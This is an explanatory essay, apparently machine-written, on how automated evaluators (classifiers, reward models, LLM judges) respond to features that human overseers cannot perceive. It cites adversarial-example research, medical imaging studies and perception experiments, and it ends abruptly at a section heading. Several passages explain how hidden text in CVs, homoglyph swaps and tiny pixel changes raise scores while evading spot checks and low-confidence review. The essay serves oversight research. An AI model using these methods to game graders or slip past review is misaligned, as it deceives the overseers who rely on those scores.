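# When automated evaluators perceive features that human overseers cannot

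## What does it mean for a checker to see what people cannot?

An automated evaluator is a program that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects an output. Exam authorities use them to mark written answers, and AI developers use them to grade the outputs of language models in training and testing. An overseer is a person responsible for judging whether a system's outputs, or the checks on them, should be trusted. Overseers rely on automated evaluators because there is too much output for people to read, and they assume that the program and people respond to roughly the same things. This is often true, but in a perceptual asymmetry, a change to an output affects the program's score without affecting people's view of the output, either because people cannot perceive the change or because they perceive it and give it no weight.

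### A simple oversight pipeline

In Texas, an automated scoring engine first marks the short answers and essays that students write in the state's standardised exams, known as STAAR. At least 25 percent then go to human scorers, and the Texas Education Agency uses their marks to monitor the engine's. According to the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the human scorers receive a random sample as well as answers for which the engine's confidence score was low.

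AI companies run similar pipelines. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a toolbox for testing whether a language model shows worrying tendencies such as deception, and the company has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates a scenario and converses with the model under test, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic says the scores pick out the most concerning transcripts for human review, so the evaluator also influences which transcripts people read. A Texan essay has some chance of reaching a human scorer regardless of its automated score, but nobody has a particular reason to open a transcript with a reassuring score. Overseers see the least with benchmark results, where they may see only an average.

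The program in the middle can be a classifier, which takes an input and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Its developers fit it to labelled examples, usually with accuracy as the only goal. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers trained this way tend to use any signal that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to a person.

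A reward model returns a number, an estimate of how good people would find a response, and developers use that number as the training signal for another model. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, set out two ways of making one. The developer can collect responses that already carry scores and fit the model to reproduce them, minimising the squared error. Or the developer can collect pairs of responses in which one won and the other lost, and fit the model to maximise the average of

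log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the winning response, y_l the losing one, r the model's score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the two scores are equal, σ gives 0.5, a coin toss. When the winner's score is 2 points higher, it gives about 0.88. Training therefore pushes the scores of winners above those of losers. Neither method includes people's reasons for their choices, so any cue that happens to accompany winning, such as greater length, can end up in the score.

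A model judge, also called LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model prompted with criteria or a rubric to apply to another model's output (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). It can work without special training, which helps explain its spread. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls it the dominant way of evaluating language models.

### What each party receives

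A person reading a document sees letters in some font and colour, laid out on a page, sometimes with pictures. A language model receives tokens, which software produces by splitting the text into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary and replacing each with a number. The model doesn't receive font, colour or position on the page unless someone supplies them separately. But tokens can preserve differences between character codes, including differences that are invisible on the page. For example, a computer stores the Latin letter "e" and its Cyrillic counterpart as different characters, though Wu and colleagues note that a person cannot tell them apart.

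Pictures reach a model as pixel values, numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. Systems differ in how they process these values. According to Stream's *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, Claude's system first shrinks large images, then counts each patch of 28 by 28 pixels as one token. A user may upload a picture 8,000 pixels wide, but recent Claude models work with at most 2,576 pixels along the longer side, so a letter twelve pixels high in the original comes out less than four pixels high. A person with the full-size scan may therefore be able to read a footnote that the model cannot.

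Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that when someone sends Claude a PDF, the system converts each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both. A person who opens the same file sees only the page. If the file contains text that the page does not display, the extraction step may still pass it to the model.

### Three kinds of asymmetry

In a *difference of input*, the evaluator receives content that the person's screen or page doesn't display. For example, if a job applicant adds a sentence in white type to the white margin of a CV, the screening model receives the sentence but the recruiter sees an empty margin. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) found hidden instructions to language models in real CVs and academic papers.

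In a *difference of sensitivity*, a person and an evaluator receive the same content, but only the evaluator can tell two versions of it apart. For example, someone might make every pixel of a photograph very slightly lighter or darker, choosing the changes to alter a classifier's label (an adversarial perturbation). The two versions look identical to a person, but the classifier may label one a cat and the other a dog.

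In a *difference of weight*, people can see the feature, but it affects only the evaluator's rating. For example, a note under an answer might state that most earlier reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found that people rated answers as equally good with and without such notes, while one model judge took off about a point and a half out of ten on average.

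The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An overseer can deal with a difference of input by looking at exactly what the evaluator received. This does not help with a difference of sensitivity, because the overseer already has the content but cannot perceive the relevant part. With a difference of weight, people can see the feature but do not think to suspect it. Some cases fit more than one category. The Cyrillic "e" belongs under sensitivity, because the page displays both letters, but it could also count as a difference of input, because the reader receives a shape and the model receives a code.

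### Measuring the difference

Xu and colleagues consider an evaluator biased if its average score shifts when outputs are changed in ways that preserve their facts and logic. If s(x) is the score for an output x and T is such a change, an unbiased evaluator satisfies E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], where E is the average over many outputs.

For perceptual asymmetry the condition on T needs to refer to people. The working definition is this. Take a change T that leaves human ratings the same within a stated margin. The asymmetry is then the mean, over a set of outputs, of

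s(T(x)) − s(x)

A positive figure means that the change raises the evaluator's score, and a negative one that it lowers it.

The phrase "within a stated margin" matters because a study that finds no significant difference between two sets of ratings has not shown that they are the same. It may have had too few raters to detect a difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets a margin in advance and can claim equivalence only if the data rule out a true difference larger than that margin in either direction. Xu and colleagues had people compare the original and altered versions of an answer on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "equivalent", and set the margin at 0.30. The lowest average in any of their comparisons was 2.94, well within the margin.

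In an invented example, an evaluator gives each of five answers a score out of ten, someone applies the same change to each answer, and the evaluator scores them again. Ten people also compare the two versions of every answer on the five-point scale.

| Answer | Score before | Score after | Shift | People's comparison (3 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | +2 | 3.0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | +2 | 3.1 |
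| C | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2.9 |
| D | 4 | 7 | +3 | 3.0 |
| E | 8 | 9 | +1 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 7.6 | +1.6 | 3.0 |

People still rate the two versions as equal, and the asymmetry is +1.6. A real study needs many more answers. Xu and colleagues used 250 pairs for each type of change that they showed to human raters. If the pass mark is 7, two answers pass before the change and all five pass after it, so a modest shift in the mean can change many decisions when many outputs score just below the threshold.

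An average can also hide individual shifts, so those are worth reporting too. Shifts of +3, −3, +2, −2 and 0 would give an asymmetry of zero even though four of the five scores had moved. Some evaluators only rank outputs, so a difference in scores is not the natural measure for them. Wu and colleagues instead count how often a reward model still ranks the better of two responses first after a change that should not affect the order. Swapping the final-answer formats of right and wrong solutions to mathematical problems could lower that figure from above 95% to 73%.

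The human side of the definition is less exact, because "people do not perceive it" always refers to particular people who answered a particular question under particular conditions. The raters in Xu and colleagues' study were computer science graduate students who could see both versions. A different panel might notice more, or less. The definition also doesn't settle who is right, since it measures only whether the evaluator and the people disagree. One could argue that a bad report from earlier reviewers is real evidence about an answer, and that a judge should take it into account.

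### Why this is not ordinary error

Automated evaluators make many mistakes that have nothing to do with hidden features. Norman and colleagues tested 21 model judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed most closely with human experts on a standard set of comparisons, but it matched them on only 85% of the pairs that had a clear winner. Corrected for chance agreement, its score was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts each time they ran, yet favoured answers in one position over the other. Their choices differed from an even split between the positions by about 12 and 19 percentage points.

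Faults like these are serious, but an overseer can find them by ordinary means. An overseer can detect a preference for position by swapping the two answers and running the judge again, and a wrong mark by reading the answer. A second scoring can also reveal discrepancies, whatever the reasons for the original marks. When the Dallas school district asked for a rescore of thousands of Texas exams, about a third of the scores went up, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

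Rereading helps much less when there is a perceptual asymmetry. Suppose the overseer in the invented example pulls answer D after the change and has no earlier version to compare it with. The text reads normally. A mark of 7 may seem generous, but evaluators and people often disagree by that much, so the overseer naturally concludes that the evaluator made a mistake on this answer. The overseer corrects D but leaves A and B, which passed for the same reason. A spot check can therefore catch a wrong score and still miss its cause, and without knowing the cause, the overseer can't search for other affected answers. Sending low-confidence cases to people, as Texas does, may not help either, because a feature that changes the score may leave the engine's confidence high.

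Automated checkers can detect features that even experts miss, and this can happen without anyone tampering with the output. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally thought close to impossible. On X-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then looked for the feature responsible. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, barely better than guessing, and removing the information about bone density hardly reduced performance. The models still performed well after the researchers filtered the images until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays. The researchers found no single feature or region of the image that explained the models' performance.

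These models were trained to predict race, so the result does not prove that a model trained for another task, such as diagnosing pneumonia, relies on the same information. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that some do, because earlier studies had found that diagnostic models perform unequally across racial groups, but they did not test this. They did establish that the images contain information about race that a model can use, and that a radiologist rereading an image would probably not notice if a model used it.

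Watermark detectors are designed to detect what people cannot see. A watermark is a mark placed in text, an image or a file so that a program can detect it later but people do not notice it. Model judges can also find faults that users miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used model judges to examine ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. Some of the misbehaviour they identified appeared to be "imperceptible to human users". The judges supported their diagnoses with quotations from the conversations, which an overseer can check.

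Answer D comes with no such evidence. It scored 4 on its merits and failed. After a change that no reader can perceive, it scores 7 and passes, and an overseer who receives only the scores has no reason to read the answer.

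## Why do models respond to patterns that people do not perceive?

Researchers have studied this question mostly in image classifiers, where it is easy to measure how much a picture has changed. They have two main explanations. The first is that a model adds up so many input values that changes too small for a person to notice can have a large total effect. The second is that ordinary data contain patterns that predict the right answer but mean nothing to a person, and models learn these patterns in training. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different views of whether a model that responds to such patterns is making a mistake.

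### How small changes add up

The arithmetic comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A typical image file allows 256 levels for each colour value, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. They argued that a sensible classifier should give two pictures the same label if they differ by less than that, but even a very simple classifier can fail to do so.

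A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose someone may move each value by at most ε, up or down. To raise the score as far as possible, they move a value up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. Every one of the n changes then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total rise is

ε × m × n

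where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. If the classifier's weights average 0.01 in absolute value, and each input value moves by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the sigmoid function, a rise of 5.9 from a score of −3 increases the probability from about 5% to about 95%.

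If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by ε × m × √n, which is about 0.015 if all the weights are the same size. Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every point, but the worst-case one shifts the score almost 400 times as far. The gap widens as pictures get larger. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has only 784 values, so with the same average weight, its worst-case shift is about 0.03.

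*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, calculates the smallest change to every value that alters the label. Moving each value by the size of the score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes brings the score to zero. In the example that sum is about 1,505, so a score of 3 falls to zero when each value moves by 0.002, about half the smallest step an image file can store. Moving half of the values by a whole step has about the same effect.

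Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. They tested this on GoogLeNet, a network that labels photographs, and altered its label for a picture by changing pixel values by about the smallest step an image file can store. They also trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Changes of up to a quarter of the range of pixel values, chosen to cause the most errors, raised the error rate to 99%. People can see changes that large, but they can still read the digits, and the added pattern doesn't look like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

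Training on random noise was a poor defence, as expected from the arithmetic. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, and two networks trained on randomly noisy digits did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on worst-case changes instead, it misclassified 17.9%. An overseer who tests an evaluator by adding random noise to its inputs therefore learns little about how it would respond to a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

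The linear account shows how imperceptible changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't perceive. Goodfellow and colleagues compared what the classifiers had learned to a Potemkin village, because it looks convincing on ordinary pictures but is a façade elsewhere.

### Patterns that predict the right label

Ilyas and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion five years later: the patterns are real, and models use them because they work. Their argument needs some definitions. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a photograph is. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if

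E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.

In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is *robust* if this still holds after the worst change δ that the rules permit:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second test, because a small change can reverse what it indicates.

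In an invented example, two features help tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). Ear shape has a usefulness of 0.8, and no permitted change to the photograph can lower that by more than 0.1, so it stays at 0.7 or above and the feature is robust. A faint texture has a usefulness of 0.3, but a permitted change can lower that by 2, to −1.7. The texture therefore helps on untouched photographs but indicates the wrong animal on ones altered this way. A classifier trained only for accuracy will generally use both features.

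Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building training sets that look mislabelled. They started from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine. For each photograph, they picked a new class, made a small change that led an existing classifier to assign that class, and stored the altered picture under the new label. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

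| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give accuracies of about 10% and 11%. A person who learned the classes from the altered pictures would do no better, since the labels have almost nothing to do with what the pictures show. The classifiers must have learned from the small changes, and what they learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

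Relabeling images by a fixed rule is a harder test than relabeling them at random. Random labels might still correlate slightly with the visible content, which would help the classifier a little. A fixed rule might label every dog "cat" and every cat "frog", so a classifier that learned the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The classifier trained under the fixed rule still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

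The same account explains why an altered picture that misleads one model often misleads others. Models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features affects all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a mislabelled set of pictures made with one classifier. The designs that learned most from this set were also misled most often by pictures altered to fool that classifier.

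Ilyas and colleagues concluded that models' errors on adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". Nothing in the training data marks an animal's ears as a legitimate feature and a faint texture as an illegitimate one. People make that distinction, but ordinary training doesn't include it. This is a problem for oversight because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, no explanation of a model's verdicts can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to a person while the model relies on features that people can't read.

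### How far the feature account goes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that predicting a label is not enough to make a feature real. A meaningless mark stamped on every training picture of a cat would predict "cat" too. They proposed that a real feature should remain useful when a model learns in other ways. Besides supervised learning, in which a model learns from labels, they tried three methods that need no labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise.

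Li and colleagues made one set of pictures that kept only robust features and another that kept only non-robust ones, and trained models on each set by all four methods. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of each model to measure how much it had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by what the same method achieves with ordinary pictures, and took the lowest result across the methods. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although the non-robust features reached 0.645 with supervised learning. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to a particular way of training.

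This weakens the claim that the features capture something about cats and dogs. It is less reassuring about automated evaluators, because classifiers and reward models usually learn from labels, and the shortcuts work in that setting.

Another possibility is that the unreadable patterns are fragments of readable ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that a non-robust feature may respond to a small detail of something people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which looks like noise out of context. They trained classifiers on mislabelled sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on pictures rebuilt so that only robust features were informative. The classifiers did better than chance, which would not be expected if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

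With random labels, the models scored between 21% and 23% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing gives 10%. With labels shifted by a fixed rule, they scored only 11% to 14% on those pictures, but 22% to 24% on a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs, about twice the rate of guessing. Springer and colleagues treat the fixed-rule figures as a lower bound, because the visible shapes reduce the scores. So at least some non-robust features are connected with things that people can see, though the experiment can't measure what share.

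The most useful correction comes from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026). The paper separates altered pictures that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one model. The researchers trained four more copies of a classifier, identical except for their random starting points. A change that exploits a feature any such model would learn should also affect the copies, while a change that exploits a quirk of the first model should hardly affect them. Their measure compares how far the copies' average output moves with how far it normally moves between real pictures of the two classes. A value of 1 means that the copies respond as if the class had really changed, and 0 means that they don't respond at all.

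The answer depended on the size of the change. Among CIFAR-10 pictures whose label changed when each value could move by at most 1/255, 64.3% scored below 0.1 on this measure. The share fell to 39.6% at a limit of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255, and 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest changes, which people are least likely to notice, therefore worked mostly through flaws of the individual model. They also worked less often, and at 1/255 the classifier still labelled about two-thirds of the pictures correctly. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two types.

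Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with a fixed rule. For the fixed rule, Ilyas and colleagues had reported 43.7%, and Springer and colleagues' version gave only 21.9%. All three fixed-rule results are above chance, but the size of the effect depends on the set-up. When Crawford and colleagues built the sets only from changes that did not affect the copies, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing, so such changes contain nothing that helps with ordinary photographs.

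The two types of altered picture also respond differently to further changes. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to both. Pictures altered in the usual way kept their false label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of those that affected only one model went back to the correct label. Checking an evaluator's output against a second copy could therefore expose a flaw in the first, but both copies would probably make the same mistake when the change exploits a feature they share.

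Learned features cannot explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) shows that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data, also have them. The feature account is still the best explanation of why separately trained models share a weakness, and the linear account is still the best explanation of why a small change can be enough. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that newer evaluators, model judges that grade images, can also give higher scores after changes that people do not see.

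### Race in X-rays

These experiments all used altered pictures, but Gichoya and colleagues' models inferred patients' race from unaltered X-rays. A model given a patient's age, sex, disease and build, but no image, scored only about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The image models still scored above 0.95 when the X-rays were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and they did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases they did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole.

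In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race.

The model in the comparison, CheXzero, had learned to recognise disease by matching X-rays with written reports, without any labels for race. Without changing the model, Yang and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to its internal values, which scored 0.78 at identifying Black patients. Models trained specifically to predict race score higher, but the result shows that a system built for diagnosis can contain information about race without anyone intending it. CheXzero also missed disease more often in Black, female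 and younger patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists reading the same X-rays. Yang and colleagues think the hidden information may help explain these gaps, but they did not prove it.

Later work suggests that models recognise race in chest X-rays at least partly from cues other than anatomical differences that radiologists overlook. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way an X-ray is taken affects how well a model recognises race, and that correcting for this reduces missed diagnoses in underserved groups. *RadDiff* (2026) introduces a tool that describes in words how two sets of medical images differ. Its test classifier was trained on 15,000 chest X-rays, with equal numbers from White, Asian and Black patients. Based on a comparison of the images that the classifier labelled most confidently,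 the paper concludes that non-biological cues largely drive such predictions.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* supports this reading. Models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other hospitals. Their predictions of race were weaker and did not generalize well to other hospitals. The paper concludes that the models were inferring race from known differences between the groups of patients.

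Differences between hospitals cannot fully explain the results, however, because Gichoya and colleagues' models also performed well when they learned from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. Settings can still vary between patients on the same machine. It is unclear how much of the signal comes from the body and how much from the procedure, and a radiologist can't tell by looking at the image.

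### Artefact or knowledge?

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, the artefact, which is a pattern that the method of observation produces. Unlike noise, an artefact can be informative. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light was, although there was no flare in the scene. Buckner's own example is a forest near a German cycling route, where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shapes in his vision perfectly predicted that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day, but they were not part of the forest.

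Therefore, neither accurate prediction nor people's failure to see a non-robust feature can settle whether that feature exists in the world. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to a person may be vivid to them. Buckner also points to AlphaFold, which predicted protein shapes far better than earlier methods in its first international competition. He suggests that it may have relied on complex patterns, spread along the whole protein, that no scientist could grasp.

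Buckner traces the question of why human perception should be the standard to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has seen is green. Every one is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green before a certain future date or blue after it, yet people expect emeralds seen after that date to be green. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. This is a reason to trust human perception on familiar matters, but people may still miss the patterns that matter in an X-ray or a protein, and the patterns they miss may still hold in future.

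If a feature is an artefact, people lose nothing by being unable to see it, and their judgement is a reasonable check on the model. Developers should try to remove the feature, or at least find out when it misleads. If the feature is knowledge, an overseer who rejects every verdict that people can't confirm will reject some correct ones. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions a likely case of knowledge, in which neural networks predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients report, including pain behind previously unexplained racial disparities. These predictions can be checked against the patients' own reports, which don't depend on what a radiologist can see.

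Buckner doesn't think one answer will fit every feature, and the answer may depend on the purpose. For example, a trace of an X-ray machine's settings is useful to someone auditing the equipment but could mislead someone diagnosing pneumonia. He proposes sorting features by type and cause, and he also proposes two tests. The first checks whether different methods find the same feature independently. Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods is in effect such a test, and non-robust image features did badly in it. The second test is to intervene. If changing the X-ray machine's settings alters the predicted race of the same patient, the model is responding to the procedure rather than the patient.

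Whether an automated evaluator should respond to a feature that people cannot see depends on what its score is meant to measure. If the score is meant to predict how good a picture will look to people, a change that nobody can see should not affect it, even if the change exploits a pattern that predicts people's ratings of unaltered pictures. (The limit of what people can see is less sharp than this suggests, since Buckner cites an experiment in which altered pictures misled people who had little time to look.) If the score is meant to detect disease, a feature that no radiologist can see may be a good reason for a diagnosis, but only while it remains correlated with the disease. A feature that someone can alter without affecting the patient may predict well in ordinary use and then fail once a person benefits from a higher score or a system is trained to raise it.

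## How invisible are these changes to people?

Researchers usually call an adversarial perturbation imperceptible because it is small. They limit how much each pixel value may change, often to 8/255 of the full range, and assume people will not see changes within that limit. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers on such perturbations and found that 27 measured size from pixel values alone. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, about a fifth assumed without evidence that the measure matches human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

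When researchers do test people, the answer depends on what "imperceptible" means. It can mean any of four things:

- People cannot *detect* the change, so they cannot tell that someone has altered the picture.
- People cannot *name* the change, so they cannot say what it makes the model see.
- The change does not *influence* people, even in judgements they can't explain.
- People would not *rate* the picture differently.

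Evidence about whether people notice a change does not establish whether it affects their ratings or their answers. Someone may notice a faint grain in a photograph of a cat and still rate the photograph as highly as before, while someone who notices nothing may still lean slightly towards one answer.

### Test designs and chance performance

In a yes/no test, people see one picture at a time and say whether someone has altered it. There is no fixed chance level, because a person who always answers "altered" will catch every altered picture. The hit rate, or the share of altered pictures that people call altered, therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of untouched pictures that they call altered. If people can't tell the difference, the two rates will be equal. Psychologists combine them in a measure of sensitivity:

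d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell altered pictures from untouched ones.

In a small study in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged whether pictures were original or modified. They called untouched pictures original in 91.5% of trials and one kind of altered picture original in 57%. That is a hit rate of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. People could clearly tell the two kinds apart, though they missed many of the altered pictures. Comparing the 57% with the 50% that the paper gives as chance makes the changes seem better hidden than they were.

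In a forced-choice test, people see two pictures and must pick the altered one. Guessing gives 50% correct, and a general reluctance to call pictures altered doesn't affect the score. On the usual assumptions, a d′ of 1.2 corresponds to about 80% correct. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of faces but could also answer that both were the same. The paper reports chance performance for changes of up to 4/255 and 60.8% correct at 8/255. These figures are hard to compare with those from a true forced choice, because a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would score zero rather than 50%.

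In a brief-display test, people see a picture for a fraction of a second, then a pattern that interrupts further processing, and then choose between two labels. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, but it is more useful to compare people's accuracy on the altered pictures with their accuracy on untouched pictures and on pictures with a harmless change of the same size, since any change might make a picture harder to recognise.

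### Can people detect the change?

The largest yes/no test is a survey of 330 people in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025). Each person judged 50 pictures, consisting of ten bird photographs each shown unaltered and with changes of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They detected most of the changes at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255, the limit that many researchers treat as safely invisible.

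Unlike an ordinary overseer, these people knew that some pictures were altered, had seen examples of a strong and a weak change, and saw each bird several times. They were still far less sensitive to the changes than the models were. An ordinary classifier trained on the same collection identified 73.7% of untouched birds correctly, but only 0.15% after changes of up to 1/255.

The size of a change does not by itself predict how many people will notice it. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who were looking for alterations flagged only 42% of altered pictures at 16/255, twice the size that most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants detected. In a second test, ten people had to pick the 20 most altered pictures out of 40, all of which contained changes of up to 16/255 made by four methods. They picked 84% of the pictures altered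 by one method but only about 30% of those altered by two others. Because they had to pick half of the pictures, the 30% only shows that these changes were less visible than the rest.

Where a change is made also affects whether people notice it. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, showed 35 people 240 pairs of pictures for five seconds each and asked whether the two were identical. People noticed changes spread over the whole picture much more often than changes confined to highly detailed areas, where a little more variation does not stand out. They called pairs with the confined changes identical more than half the time, but significantly less often than pairs that really were identical. This only partly supports the paper's conclusion that people do not perceive pictures with confined changes as different from the originals.

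Sen and colleagues measured the threshold by having participants use arrow keys to strengthen a change until they could just notice it. The analysis kept the 42 of 68 people who passed every attention check. On a picture of a cat, one change affected 288 red values scattered at random, and the typical participant noticed it when each value had moved by 62 levels out of 255. When the 288 values were around the cat's eyes, 37 levels were enough. People also noticed weaker changes when the patch was larger. A patch of 8 by 12 pixels had to change by 35 levels, but a patch of 101 by 101 pixels had to change by only 12. A limit of 20 levels per value would therefore allow a large patch that most people notice while ruling out a small one that most people miss.

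### Can a change influence people who still see the original picture?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Some photographs had an added pattern that pushed models towards the wrong label. Others had the same pattern turned upside down, which keeps its size and texture almost the same but hardly affects models.

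Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on untouched ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on photographs with the upside-down pattern. Elsayed and colleagues also tested photographs for which neither label was right, such as one of an aeroplane pushed towards "dog". People chose the pushed label more often than chance, so the changes steered their choices as well as making the pictures harder to recognise.

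The researchers deliberately made the changes large enough to notice, at 32 levels or more, so this experiment did not test invisible changes. The result also depended on the brief display, since people with unlimited time generally gave the right label.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed both conditions. They used changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and gave people as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each pushed towards a different category. For example, one version of an omelette picture might be pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck.

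With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the version that the change favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model that had played no part in designing the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny but reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. People's answers for the same pair of pictures also depended on which question they were asked, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted version.

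So a change can influence people even when it is small enough that they would mostly miss it in a yes/no test. But the influence appeared only because the researchers asked people to compare two nearly identical pictures on a quality that neither really had. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even at 16 levels.

Finding the effect also took a very large study. Each participant made 96 such choices, spread over the four sizes. With eight people judging 50 pictures each, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, too large to detect a 2-point effect.

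### Can people name what the model sees?

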